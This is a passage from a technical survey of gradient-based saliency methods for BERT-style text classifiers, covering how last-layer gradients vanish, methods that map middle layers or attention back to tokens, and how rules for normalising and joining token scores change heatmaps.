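$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{\mathrm{CLS}}}=w_c,\qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_i}=0\ \text{ for every other token.}$$

A head with more layers would replace $w_c$ with a gradient that depends on the text, but the gradients for the other vectors would still be zero because the head never receives them. Integrated gradients also gives these vectors zero, since the logit does not depend on them at any point on the path from the baseline and their average gradient is therefore zero.

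Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GradToken*, describe the other tokens of the last layer as untrained for this reason. This is only partly true of BERT, because pre-training it to predict hidden words trains the output at any position. Fine-tuning a [CLS] classifier, however, sends no training signal through the other last-layer outputs.

If the classification head averages all the token vectors and then applies one linear layer, every token has the gradient $w_c/n$, and Grad-CAM reduces to CAM. The scores then give the exact contribution of each position to the class logit, but not of each word, because 12 layers of attention have mixed information from other tokens into each $h_i$.

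With a [CLS] head, the nearest usable vectors are those at the output of layer 11. A word can affect the logit from there only if [CLS] attends to it in layer 12. For one attention head, let $p_i$ be the weight that [CLS] gives to word $i$, $m_i$ the matching score behind that weight, $v_i$ the word's value and $a=\sum_i p_iv_i$ the output. Ignoring biases, the chain rule gives the word's per-token score:

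$$g_i\cdot h_i=p_i\big(u\cdot v_i+m_i\,u\cdot(v_i-a)\big),\qquad u=\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a}.$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the word's value and the second from its effect on the attention weights. The factor $p_i$ multiplies both, so a word that [CLS] barely attends to in this last step scores close to zero, even if the prediction depends on it. In the example, [CLS] might attend strongly to the position of "good" and barely to "not". "Good" would then get most of the score, even though "not" had determined the label several layers earlier.

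"The last layer" can also mean a tensor inside that layer. Wall and colleagues note that pytorch-grad-cam, a popular library, takes a vision transformer's vectors just after a layer's first LayerNorm, before attention. In the last layer, those vectors can still affect [CLS] through attention, so their gradients need not be zero. After the second LayerNorm, the only remaining step processes each token separately, so the gradients at the image patches are exactly zero. Using "the last layer" could therefore produce a heatmap in one paper and a blank image in another.

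### Mapping a middle layer back to the words

To map the scores of a middle layer back to the words, Hou and Castanon use a part of the pre-trained model that fine-tuning normally discards. During pre-training, a language-model head turns the final vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is how the model guesses hidden words. Hou and Castanon apply this head to vectors from earlier layers. Their procedure has five steps:

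1. Run the classifier on the text, take the vectors at the output of the chosen layer, and compute the signed per-token product $s_j=g_j\cdot h_j$ at each position $j$ for the predicted class.
2. Pass each $h_j$ to the language-model head, which returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Keep only the probabilities of tokens that occur in the text. Call the probability of token $t$ at position $j$ $D_{tj}$.
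4. If desired, keep only the few largest of these probabilities at each position and set the others to zero.
5. Give each token the sum of all position scores, weighted by its probabilities:

$$s_t^{\text{decoded}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j D_{tj}\,s_j\Big).$$

Suppose the three positions of "not good film" have the following scores for the class "negative review" at a middle layer, and the language-model head returns the probabilities on the right. The remaining 0.1 in each row is the probability of words outside the text.

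| Position | Score $s_j$ | Probability of "not" | of "good" | of "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| good | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| film | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Without decoding, "good" scores 4 and "not" scores 1. With decoding, the score for "not" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.0, and the score for "good" is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.9. The sum for "film" is 0.1 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.3, which ReLU sets to zero. "Not" now ranks first because the head still detects some of it at the position of "good".

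The paper's pseudocode instead applies ReLU to each product before adding, so negative products no longer count. "Not" stays at 2.0, but "good" rises to 2.1 and "film" to 0.4, so "good" ranks first again. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the two versions.

The probabilities may not measure what the method needs. The language-model head estimates how likely each word is at a position, and the method treats that probability as the input word's share of the vector. But a vector can carry the effect of "not" without making "not" a likely word there. The head was also trained only on the last layer's output. Hou and Castanon conjecture that every layer's output is roughly a weighted combination of its input, so all layers share one space that the head can decode, and that fine-tuning changes the weights little.

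Decoding also produces only one score per distinct token, so both occurrences of "good" in "good acting but not a good film" get the same score, although the first supports a positive label and the second a negative one.

### Hiding and revealing tokens

Hou and Castanon tested the scores on RoBERTa base, a 12-layer model closely related to BERT. In the hiding test, they replaced tokens one at a time with a mask token, starting with the highest-scored, and blocked attention to them. In the revealing test, they started with a fully masked text and uncovered the highest-scored tokens first. They recorded the classifier's accuracy as the share of hidden or revealed tokens grew and computed the area under the curve. A lower area is better for hiding, and a higher area is better for revealing. The main text describes hiding the least important tokens first, but the appendix describes the opposite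 order, which fits this scoring.

These are the results for the 872 validation sentences of SST-2:

| Score | Revealing | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| Grad-CAM at the input | 0.797 | 0.713 |
| Decoded, layer 5 | 0.832 | 0.640 |
| Decoded, layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 |
| Decoded, layer 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 |
| Decoded, layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 |
| Integrated gradients, larger model | 0.804 | 0.756 |

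Decoded layer 7 performs much better than the input layer in both tests. The comparison with integrated gradients is less informative, because those scores came from RoBERTa large and used only ten steps. RoBERTa large is more accurate, and a more accurate classifier tends to have a larger area in both tests, whatever the quality of the scores.

On AG News, which sorts news items into four topics, all methods explained a RoBERTa base model, and several costlier ones did better:

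| Score | Revealing | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Grad-CAM at the input | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Decoded, layer 6 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Decoded, layer 8 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| Decoded, layer 9 | 0.879 | 0.774 |
| LIME | 0.851 | 0.792 |
| Occlusion | 0.894 | 0.731 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.905 | 0.567 |

Shapley sampling, which did clearly best on the hiding test, adds the tokens to a baseline one by one in 25 random orders and averages the changes in the output. For a text of 40 tokens, that takes about 1,000 forward passes, while the decoded score needs a single backward pass. Hou and Castanon also note that methods which alter the text and watch the prediction are in effect optimised for the hiding test. LIME's poor result is weak evidence against the method, since it had only 25 altered texts per explanation, compared with 3,000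 in the planted-shortcut experiments.

The layers in both tables are the best of twelve, and Hou and Castanon picked them with the same two tests on the same texts. This makes the decoded scores look better than a user should expect on a new classifier, where nobody knows the best layer in advance. On SST-2 the advantage is probably real, because four neighbouring layers all clearly beat the input. The pattern is less regular on AG News, where layers 6 and 8 are among the best three but layer 7, the best on SST-2, is not.

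The gains also shrink with a different saliency score. In an appendix, Hou and Castanon replaced the Grad-CAM product with a score based on the gradient of the loss. On AG News, the result for revealing was 0.883 at the input. Decoding at layer 6 raised it to 0.891, but decoding at layers 5 and 7 lowered it to 0.866 and 0.847.

The results do not separate the effect of depth from the effect of decoding, because the tables compare an undecoded input layer with decoded middle layers. Results for layer 7 without decoding would show how much the language-model head contributes.

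Hou and Castanon also checked whether the top tokens differ between classes. They summed each token's scores over all texts with the same predicted class, gave more weight to words that are rare in Wikipedia, and compared the top 50 tokens for each pair of classes. The lists for world news and sport shared 20 tokens with Shapley sampling, including "Reuters", "Tuesday" and "yesterday", and none with decoded layer 6. Lists without overlap are easier to interpret, but a classifier may use the name of a news agency as evidence for more than one topic, and a method that leaves the name out would then be less faithful.

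### Scores from attention weights

Attention weights already connect pairs of tokens, so some methods use them to bring information from deeper layers back to the words. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, multiply each attention weight by the positive part of its own gradient. Let $A^{lm}_{ji}$ be the weight with which token $j$ attends to token $i$ in head $m$ of layer $l$. With $L$ layers and $M$ heads per layer, the score of token $i$ is

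$$s_i=\frac{1}{LMn}\sum_{l,m,j}A^{lm}_{ji}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^{lm}_{ji}}\right).$$

A token scores highly if other tokens attend to it and more attention would raise the logit. Base BERT has 144 heads, and Barkan and colleagues found many attention weights near zero with negative gradients. The ReLU comes before the sum because these entries would otherwise outweigh the few useful ones.

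This formula follows their verbal description, in which a token's score depends on the attention it receives. Their printed equation instead sums along the rows of the attention matrix, and a row normally holds the attention a token gives to other tokens. The difference matters most in the last layer, where only the [CLS] row can affect the logit, so summing along rows would give every word a score of zero.

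Barkan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on several datasets, kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens (30% for the longer IMDB reviews) and masked the rest. On AG News the classifier then reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, of 0.921, compared with 0.942 on the full text. Without the ReLU it reached only 0.778. But the token scores on AG News came from the logit of the true class, so the label had already influenced which tokens were kept. In a second test, masking the top 20% lowered accuracy on SST by 0.195, more than with any other method they tried. On AG News, accuracy fell further when they chose tokens by the attention weights of [CLS] alone, by 0.177 compared with 0.140.

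Attention gradients also have an arbitrary zero point. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so we can add the same vector to all the values in a head and subtract its effect from the bias that follows without changing the model's predictions. But this changes the gradient for each weight, so the ReLU may keep different entries. Two models with identical predictions can therefore get different Grad-SAM scores, much as gradient × input depends on where the embedding space has its zero.

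GradToken works with the queries and keys behind the attention weights. It takes the gradient of the logit with respect to the query of [CLS] in the last layer, a tensor where the gradient is not zero, and multiplies it by the key of every other token. It then combines the results with $\bar A$, the average attention matrix of the lower layers. With $H$ heads, the score is

$$s_i=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j\bar A_{ij}\;k_{h,j}\cdot\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial q_{h,\mathrm{CLS}}}\Big).$$

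The product of key and gradient estimates whether the logit would rise if the [CLS] query matched this token's key more closely. As in pooled Grad-CAM, the same gradient weights every token, so a word can score high merely because its key resembles the keys of other words.

The step with $\bar A$ is questionable for text. Since $\bar A_{ij}$ is the weight with which token $i$ attends to token $j$, each token receives the scores of the tokens it attends to. If "good" attends to "not", for example, "good" receives score from "not". Tracing evidence back to its source would require passing score from "good" to "not" instead. On images, where neighbouring patches often attend to each other, the step may mainly smooth the scores.

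Cheng and colleagues designed GradToken for images, and most of their evidence comes from image experiments. When they erased the highest-scored pixels of ImageNet pictures first, the area under the accuracy curve was 15.97% for GradToken and 34.06% for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Their one text experiment used BERT on film reviews in which people had marked the words that justify the label. GradToken's top tokens matched the marked words better than those of six other methods, whether they took the top 10 tokens or the top 80. This is evidence that GradToken agrees with human readers, but it doesn't show that the scores are faithful to how BERT reached its prediction.

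### Adding up several layers

Instead of choosing a layer, a method can use all of them. Contrast-CAT adds up its products over every layer, with $r_i^l$ as the reference vector and $a_i^l$ as the token's average attention at that layer:

$$s_i=\sum_{l=1}^{L}a_i^l\;g_i^l\cdot(h_i^l-r_i^l).$$

If the classification head reads only [CLS], the last layer adds nothing to the words' scores, as explained above, so the sum effectively covers only the earlier layers.

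Han and colleagues evaluate this formula with 30 reference texts per class, which produces 30 heatmaps for one prediction. They then delete the top tokens of each heatmap one by one and record how far the predicted probability falls. They average only the heatmaps whose mean fall is at least one standard deviation above the mean across all 30. If the falls followed a bell curve, about five heatmaps would remain.

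The main test of Contrast-CAT removes between 10% and 90% of the tokens, highest-scored first, and plots the fall in probability. A larger area under this curve is better. On SST-2 with BERT, the area was 0.654 for Contrast-CAT and 0.461 for AttCAT. Grad-SAM scored 0.356, below the 0.386 of the last layer's raw attention weights, although it had beaten attention in Barkan and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over four datasets, Contrast-CAT's area was 1.52 times as large with all layers as with the second-to-last layer alone.

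Han and colleagues select heatmaps with one deletion test and then evaluate them with another. Part of the lead over AttCAT may come from this selection, which AttCAT doesn't have. With randomly chosen references, the area on SST-2 was 0.433, slightly below AttCAT's, so subtracting an arbitrary reference doesn't help. A fairer comparison would give every method 30 candidate heatmaps and the same filter. The filter adds at least 30 forward passes per text.

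Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, replace the single gradient at each layer with integrated gradients. For layer $l$, with a zero baseline and $m=50$ steps, token $t$ gets the relevance

$$R_t^l=h_t^l\cdot\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_t^l}\Big|_{\frac rm h^l}.$$

The bar means that the gradient comes from a run in which all vectors of that layer are at the fraction $r/m$ of their real values. Mersha and Kalita rescale these relevances, multiply them by the gradients of the attention weights, average over heads and add the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the skip connection. After making each row sum to one, they multiply the matrices of all $B$ layers:

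$$\bar A^{l}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^{l,h}}\odot\mathrm{Norm}(R^l)+I,\qquad C=\bar A^{1}\bar A^{2}\cdots\bar A^{B}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The general formula can also mix in the relevances without attention gradients, but that option is off in all the experiments. Entry $C_{ij}$ is meant to be the influence of token $j$ on token $i$, so for a [CLS] classifier the natural scores are in the [CLS] row.

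After the rescaling and the multiplications, the scores no longer add up as those of integrated gradients do, and Mersha and Kalita claim only approximate conservation for the final map. The paper also defines its layer vectors ambiguously, as the input to each layer but with the last vector equal to the output of the final layer. If the last vector is that output, the words' relevance at the last layer would be zero with a [CLS] head.

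On film reviews with human-marked words, the method agreed with the annotators better than gradient × input, ordinary integrated gradients and LRP. Mersha and Kalita report deletion and insertion tests only for images, so the method's deletion performance on text classifiers can't be compared with that of Contrast-CAT or the decoded scores. On images, its deletion area was 0.215, against 0.237 for the next best method (lower is better). Base BERT would need about 12 × 50 = 600 forward and backward passes for one explanation, and they recommend the method for offline analysis.

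### More than a hundred heatmaps for one model

In an August 2026 audit of 175 papers on vision transformers, Wall and colleagues found that few specified which of the many possible heatmaps they used. Of these papers, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM or variants for convolutional networks, and 13 cited no source for the method. The 26 that justified their adaptation or named one they had followed used 13 distinct methods, six based on token vectors and seven on attention weights.

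One model can yield more than 100 heatmaps. The standard vision transformer has 12 layers, and Wall and colleagues list six tensors in each, from the vectors after the first LayerNorm to the layer's final output. They also list two ways to weight each tensor, with the average gradient or the [CLS] gradient, which makes 144 combinations before counting maps of raw attention. When they computed these heatmaps for a photograph of a terrier, some highlighted the dog, some highlighted the background, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected picture. Middle layers often gave more plausible results than the last one.

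The count of 144 applies almost unchanged to BERT, which has the same number of layers and the same parts in a slightly different order. If anything, it is too low for text, because the per-token form is a third common weighting and including it would raise the count to 216. Some of these combinations are useless for known reasons. In BERT, for example, the per-token score at a sum just before LayerNorm is close to zero for every token.

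The audit's percentages apply only to image research. Wall and colleagues searched computer-vision proceedings, one machine-learning conference and one open-access journal, and nobody has done the same count for text classifiers. The finding about middle layers doesn't transfer to text either, because it rests on how well one set of heatmaps matched a visible dog, and a sentence has no outline to compare with. Hou and Castanon's results also favour middle layers, but they are for decoded scores, and the layers were chosen after the results were known.

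Wall and colleagues ask authors to report the tensor, the layer, the differentiated output, the treatment of special tokens and every dimension they average or sum over. For a text classifier, it also matters whether the head reads [CLS] or an average of all tokens, because this determines whether the last layer provides any usable gradients. Authors who try several layers should report how many they tried and choose between them using texts excluded from the evaluation.

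## Normalising the scores

Raw saliency scores have no fixed range, because their size depends on the model's logits and gradients. Researchers usually rescale them before using them to colour the words of a sentence or select the important ones. The choice of normalisation rule affects how the scores are interpreted, because some rules make an irrelevant word look mildly important and others erase the evidence against a class.

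### Eight rules on one example

The per-token scores for "not good film" were −2, 4 and 0 before ReLU. The table shows the results of applying eight rules to them. In the rules, $s_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, and $\bar s$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the text's scores.

| Rule | Formula | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then division by the maximum | $\max(s_i,0)\,/\,\max_j \max(s_j,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
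| Min-max | $(s_i-\min_j s_j)\,/\,(\max_j s_j-\min_j s_j)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Division by the largest absolute value | $s_i\,/\,\max_j\lvert s_j\rvert$ | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute values divided by their sum | $\lvert s_i\rvert\,/\,\sum_j\lvert s_j\rvert$ | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Division by the L1 norm | $s_i\,/\,\sum_j\lvert s_j\rvert$ | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Division by the L2 norm | $s_i\,/\,\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2}$ | −0.45 | 0.89 | 0 |
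| Standardisation | $(s_i-\bar s)\,/\,\sigma$ | −1.07 | 1.34 | −0.27 |
| Softmax | $e^{s_i}\,/\,\sum_j e^{s_j}$ | 0.002 | 0.980 | 0.018 |

The three rules that only divide keep the signs and ratios of the scores, so "not" still has half the strength of "good" and the opposite sign. Min-max subtracts the lowest score first, which moves the zero point. The word "film", which has no influence, rises to 0.33, while "not", the only evidence against the class, gets 0 and looks irrelevant. Standardisation also moves the zero point, and here it makes "film" look like weak evidence against the class.

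Softmax turns differences into ratios, so the gap of 4 between "good" and "film" becomes a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. Like min-max, softmax gives the same result if we add a constant to every score. Raw scores of 1, 7 and 3, which all support the class, would therefore produce the same heatmap as −2, 4 and 0 under either method.

Published tools have no common default for normalisation. For image heatmaps, Draelos and Carin describe ReLU followed by rescaling to between 0 and 1 as standard practice, and Wall and colleagues describe min-max scaling as the typical last step for vision transformers. After ReLU, min-max scaling and division by the maximum usually give the same result, because the minimum is 0 whenever at least one position has no positive score.

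Text tools more often keep the signs. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial on a question-answering model, divides the scores by their L2 norm, as does its tutorial on classifying film reviews. The library ferret, which compares explanation methods for text models, divides by the L1 norm by default. In a notebook for the Alibi library, Seldon sets the colour scale from minus to plus the largest absolute score in the text, which has the same effect as dividing by that value. The same raw score for "good" would become 0.89, 0.67 or 1, depending on the software.

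The Learning Interpretability Tool shows gradient norms, which are unsigned, on a purple scale from 0 to 1, and signed scores on a two-colour scale from −1 to 1.

### Which rules change the ranking

Min-max, standardisation and division by a positive number all have the form $s_i'=a s_i+b$ with $a>0$. For min-max, $a$ is one divided by the range of the scores. If $s_i>s_j$, then

$$s_i'-s_j'=a\,(s_i-s_j)>0,$$

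so the two tokens stay in the same order, and tokens with equal scores stay equal. Softmax keeps the order too, because the exponential function always increases.

These rules therefore give the same result on any test that uses only the ranking of tokens by score within each text, such as deleting tokens from the highest score down or the precision measure from the planted-shortcut experiments. If a paper reports that min-max beat division by a positive maximum on one of these tests, something other than the normalisation must have changed.

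Taking absolute values can change how tokens rank. "Not" ranks below "film" by raw score but above it by absolute score, so a deletion test using absolute scores would remove "not" second. Since "not" counts against the class, removing it would probably raise the predicted probability, which the test would count as a failure.

ReLU never reverses the order of two tokens, but it can give them the same score. "Not" and "film" both get 0, and the software has to break the tie, often by position in the text. If half the tokens in a long review have negative scores, the order of the lower half of the ranking becomes arbitrary. The results of a test that deletes the lowest-scored tokens first then depend partly on the tie-breaking rule.

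*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods on image networks, takes absolute values and then applies min-max, so that its metrics assess where the scores lie and not how large they are. Min-max alone would remove the scale. Taking absolute values also turns strong evidence against a class into high importance, so "not" would score 0.5 under this rule. Unlike min-max, it can also change where the highest value lies, which matters for the pointing game, a metric in the benchmark that checks whether the highest value is on the object. Taking absolute values has no effect on methods that already apply ReLU, so it doesn't treat all methods alike.

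### What a normalised map hides

If we multiply the three raw scores by 0.01, we get −0.02, 0.04 and 0. Seven of the eight rules give exactly the same result as before, because the factor appears above and below the fraction line and cancels. For min-max with a factor $c>0$,

$$\frac{c\,s_i-c\min_j s_j}{c\max_j s_j-c\min_j s_j}=\frac{s_i-\min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j-\min_j s_j}.$$

Two texts can therefore have identical heatmaps even if the raw scores of one are a hundred times smaller than those of the other. The heatmap shows how the evidence is distributed over the words, but not how strong it is.

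Removing the scale of the scores is sometimes right. If a classifier with a single output predicts a probability of 0.99, differentiating the probability instead of the logit multiplies every score by 0.0099. Scores of −2, 4 and 0 become about −0.02, 0.04 and 0, although the model and the text are the same. But equally small scores could also come from a text in which no word matters much, and even smaller ones could be rounding error, as at BERT's embedding sum. Normalisation can make all of these cases look alike.

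Printing the divisor next to the heatmap lets readers recover the raw scores by multiplying, provided the normalisation only divides. For min-max normalisation, readers need both the minimum and the maximum. No extra number can restore the signs lost by taking absolute values, or the negative scores that ReLU sets to zero.

Softmax is the exception among the eight rules. It turns the small scores into 0.324, 0.345 and 0.331, an almost uniform map. This reflects the weak evidence, but three strong scores of 4 would also give a uniform map. The result also depends on whether we differentiate the logit or the probability, even in a classifier with a single output.

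### Zero, negative and extreme scores

Most of the rules fail when every score is zero, because they divide zero by zero. The word scores are all zero at the last layer of a classifier whose head uses only [CLS], because no gradient reaches the words. They are also all zero after ReLU if every raw score is negative, meaning that every word counts against the class. Adding a tiny constant to the divisor prevents the error and leaves the heatmap blank, but the caption should still say which of the two cases caused it. Softmax avoids the division by zero but gives each of $n$ tokens a score of $1/n$, as if they were all equally important.

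Min-max scaling hides the problem when all scores are negative. It turns −6, −1 and −3 into 0, 1 and 0.6, so the weakest evidence against the class looks like the strongest evidence for it. Dividing by the maximum without ReLU is worse, because the maximum is −1 and the scores become 6, 1 and 3, which reverses their order. The proof above doesn't cover this case because it requires a positive divisor.

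When all the scores are positive, min-max scaling causes a milder error. It turns 3, 4 and 5 into 0, 0.5 and 1, so a word with more than half the top score gets a 0. ReLU doesn't help, because there are no negative scores to remove. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

A single extreme score can distort the rest of the map because it sets the scale. Dividing 100, 4 and 2 by the maximum gives 1, 0.04 and 0.02, which makes the second and third words nearly invisible. Under min-max, an extremely low score can also distort the map. If "not" scored −50 instead of −2, the normalised score for "film" would rise from 0.33 to 0.93 even though its raw score stayed the same.

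Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found this second problem in class activation maps. They studied how well such maps locate objects when the training images have only class labels. In some images, one area with very low values brightened everything else under min-max, and the predicted box then covered almost the whole picture. They compared min-max and division by the maximum with two rules based on percentiles:

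$$\text{PaS}=\frac{s_i-\min_j s_j}{P_{90}(s)-\min_j s_j},\qquad \text{IVR}=\frac{s_i-P_p(s)}{\max_j s_j-P_p(s)},$$

where $P_p(s)$ is the value below which $p$ percent of the scores lie. PaS, from earlier work, limits the effect of extremely high values. IVR, their own proposal, limits the effect of extremely low ones, and they choose $p$ on held-out images. The table shows the results for CAM, averaged over three networks. The measure is box accuracy for ImageNet and for the bird photographs of CUB, and average precision per pixel for OpenImages.

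| Rule | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 62.36 | 61.13 | 60.01 |
| Division by the maximum | 63.50 | 62.37 | 61.37 |
| PaS | 63.57 | 60.23 | 57.21 |
| IVR | 64.18 | 64.29 | 60.62 |

Division by the maximum beat min-max on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.4 points. With the localisation method ACoL, however, min-max was slightly better. These figures measure how well a map outlines an object, so they don't predict the size of the effect on text, but the arithmetic behind the effect is the same.

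Percentiles work better for an image with hundreds of positions than for a sentence. In a text of 20 tokens, only about two lie above the 90th percentile, and clipping both to 1 would make their scores equal. For signed token scores, zero is a meaningful lower limit, so applying ReLU and dividing by the maximum handles low outliers without a percentile. For a high outlier, we can cap the colour scale and print the true value beside the word.

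### Special tokens and padding

A classifier also reads tokens that aren't words. In BERT these include [CLS] and the [SEP] token at the end of each segment, and either can get the highest score. Suppose [CLS] scores 8 in the example. Dividing by the maximum over all tokens then gives "good" 0.5 instead of 1, and with softmax its score falls from 0.98 to 0.018. If the display hides [CLS], the heatmap looks pale and the reader can't see why.

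Several published implementations include special tokens when normalising the scores. Captum's question-answering tutorial computes its norm over all 26 tokens, including one [CLS] and two [SEP]. The blog post *How to Implement Gradient Explanations for a HuggingFace Text Classification Model* divides a version of the gradient norm by its maximum, and its code doesn't exclude special tokens. By default, ferret's results table hides the first and last tokens, but only after the library has normalised the scores, so the visible absolute scores can add up to less than 1.

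Leaving special tokens out of a heatmap can hide information that the model uses. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained a small model to estimate the number of words in a sentence from the average of BERT's token vectors. In the higher layers, [SEP] and the full stop were among the tokens with the highest absolute scores. They were useful for estimating length because their vectors still reflected their position in the sentence, while the vectors of other frequent tokens had largely lost this information.

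A good compromise is to scale the word scores using only the words and report the special tokens separately. This keeps the heatmap legible and shows the reader how much of the total score lies outside the words. In the example, [CLS] would have 8 of the 14 units of absolute score, or 57%.

Padding tokens always score zero in the per-token form, but those zeros can still change a normalised map. If the real tokens score 3, 4 and 5, min-max gives 0, 0.5 and 1 without padding and 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with it. Softmax is more sensitive. Each padding token adds $e^0=1$ to the sum, so a hundred of them would lower "good" from 0.98 to 0.35. The same text could therefore get a different heatmap depending on the length of the other texts in its batch.

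Removing padding before normalising solves this. The gradient code in ferret counts the real tokens with the attention mask and keeps that many positions from the start of the sequence. This works when the padding comes at the end, but if the tokeniser pads at the front, the same step would keep padding and cut off real tokens.

### From word pieces to words

Tokenisers split rare words into pieces, but readers usually want one score per word. Suppose a negative review contains "dull", a single token with a score of 4, and "unwatchable", split into "un", "##watch" and "##able" with scores of 3, 3 and −1. (The two signs mark a piece that continues a word.)

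| Joining rule | dull | unwatchable |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 1.67 |
| Maximum | 4 | 3 |

The choice of sum, mean or maximum determines which word ranks first. The sum fits gradient × input best, because the linear estimate of the effect of setting all three vectors to zero is the sum of their products. The mean describes a typical piece, so a word can score lower just because the tokeniser splits it. The maximum ignores the piece that counts most against the class. If a word's pieces score −3 and −1, the maximum is −1. Taking the score with the largest absolute value and keeping its sign gives −3 instead.

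The sum of gradient norms can only grow with the number of pieces. We can instead treat the gradients of the pieces as one long vector, whose norm is $\sqrt{\sum_i\|g_i\|^2}$. Three pieces with a norm of 1 each then give 1.73 instead of 3. This combined norm is an upper bound on how fast the logit can change when the vectors of all the pieces move together.

The order of joining the pieces and normalising also matters. If we join by sum and then divide by the maximum, "dull" gets 0.8 and "unwatchable" gets 1. If we divide first, they get 1 and 1.25, so the ratio is the same but one score exceeds 1. Applying ReLU to the pieces before summing changes the ratio too, because it raises the sum for "unwatchable" from 5 to 6. Taking absolute values first raises it to 7.

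Min-max before summing is the most harmful combination. With −1 and 4 as the extremes, it adds 0.2 to every piece, whatever its score. A name that the tokeniser splits into five pieces, all with a score of zero, would get 5 × 0.2 = 1, as much as "dull". *How to Implement Gradient Explanations for a HuggingFace Text Classification Model* reports such splitting in tweets about a Nigerian election, where many of the names were missing from BERT's vocabulary. Combining the raw, signed scores before normalising is safest.

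Published methods that join pieces often sum their scores. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) does so for SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values by masking tokens. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that sums scores over words, sentences or paragraphs and then rescales the colours. With this summing, a paragraph of 100 tokens scoring 0.1 each would score 10, more than a decisive word scoring 4. Tenney and colleagues warn that long segments may look too important, both because of such sums and because they take up more of the screen, but they didn't find this to be a major problem in their own use cases. Showing the mean next to the sum would reveal whether a long segment scores highly only because of its length.

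Joining the pieces of a word can also remove useful detail. In Mohebbi and colleagues' tests of BERT, the ending "##s" was among the highest-scored tokens for whether a noun was singular or plural, and "##ed" and "##s" were among the highest for verb tense. A single score for the whole word would not have shown that the ending mattered. But joining is necessary to compare gradient scores with those from a method such as LIME that works on whole words. According to the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, the two kinds of result often can't be compared directly.

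### Scaling one text or a whole dataset

All the rules so far take their maximum, sum or spread from a single text. This gives every text the full range of colours, but scores from different texts can't be compared. A text with any positive evidence gets a top score of 1, even if that evidence is negligible.

Dividing every text's scores by the same constant $C$ keeps the texts comparable. $C$ could be, for example, the largest absolute score in the whole dataset. If that is 8, the scores −2, 4 and 0 become −0.25, 0.5 and 0, while −0.02, 0.04 and 0 become −0.0025, 0.005 and 0. The second text is nearly blank, which is correct if its scores are small because the evidence is weak. This scaling preserves the order of tokens across the dataset as well as within each text. The image tool histox similarly scales all the saliency maps in a list with one shared minimum and maximum.

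A single text with extreme scores can make all the others look pale. Setting $C$ to the 99th percentile of absolute scores and capping colour intensity at that value reduces this effect. $C$ should come from a fixed set of reference texts, or the scores of existing texts will change whenever someone adds a new one.

A shared scale doesn't guarantee that equal scores mean equally strong evidence. If the logit has levelled off for a decisive word, that word gets a small raw score, and rescaling by a constant can't correct this. Differentiating the probability instead of the logit makes comparisons harder still, because the scores then shrink whenever the model is confident. Comparisons between models need particular care, because one model may simply produce larger logits.

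L1 normalisation makes the absolute scores add up to 1, so their average in a text of $n$ tokens is $1/n$, or 0.05 in a 20-token sentence and 0.005 in a 200-token review. A word can therefore look ten times less important just because it appears in a longer text. With L2 normalisation, the typical absolute score falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$, from 0.22 to 0.07. Multiplying the L1-normalised scores by $n$ corrects for length. A score of 3 then means three times the average absolute score for that text, but it still does not correspond to a fixed amount of evidence.

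Captum's question-answering tutorial reports two normalised sums that are easy to misread. It computes integrated gradients, whose raw scores should add up to the difference in the model's output between the text and the baseline. It then divides the scores by their L2 norm and prints the new sum as the "attribution score", which is 1.43 for the start of the answer and 2.00 for the end. These sums no longer measure a difference in logits. For 26 tokens they must lie between −5.1 and 5.1 (±√26), and they mainly show how far the scores agree in sign.

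The tutorial also scores BERT's word, segment and position vectors separately and divides each set of scores by its own norm. For the end of the answer, the word vector for "kinds" scores 0.49 and its position vector scores 0.85. This doesn't show that position mattered more, because the two scores have different divisors. Dividing both sets by one common norm would allow the comparison.

Normalisation also affects a word's average score over many texts. If we normalise the scores within each text before averaging, every text has a similar influence, including texts whose scores are mostly noise. If we average raw scores, a few texts with large gradients can dominate the average. Reporting both averages would show whether the result depends on the scaling.

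### Thresholds

A threshold $\tau$ turns scores into a selection by keeping every token with a score of at least $\tau$. After normalisation, the same threshold corresponds to a different raw score in each text:

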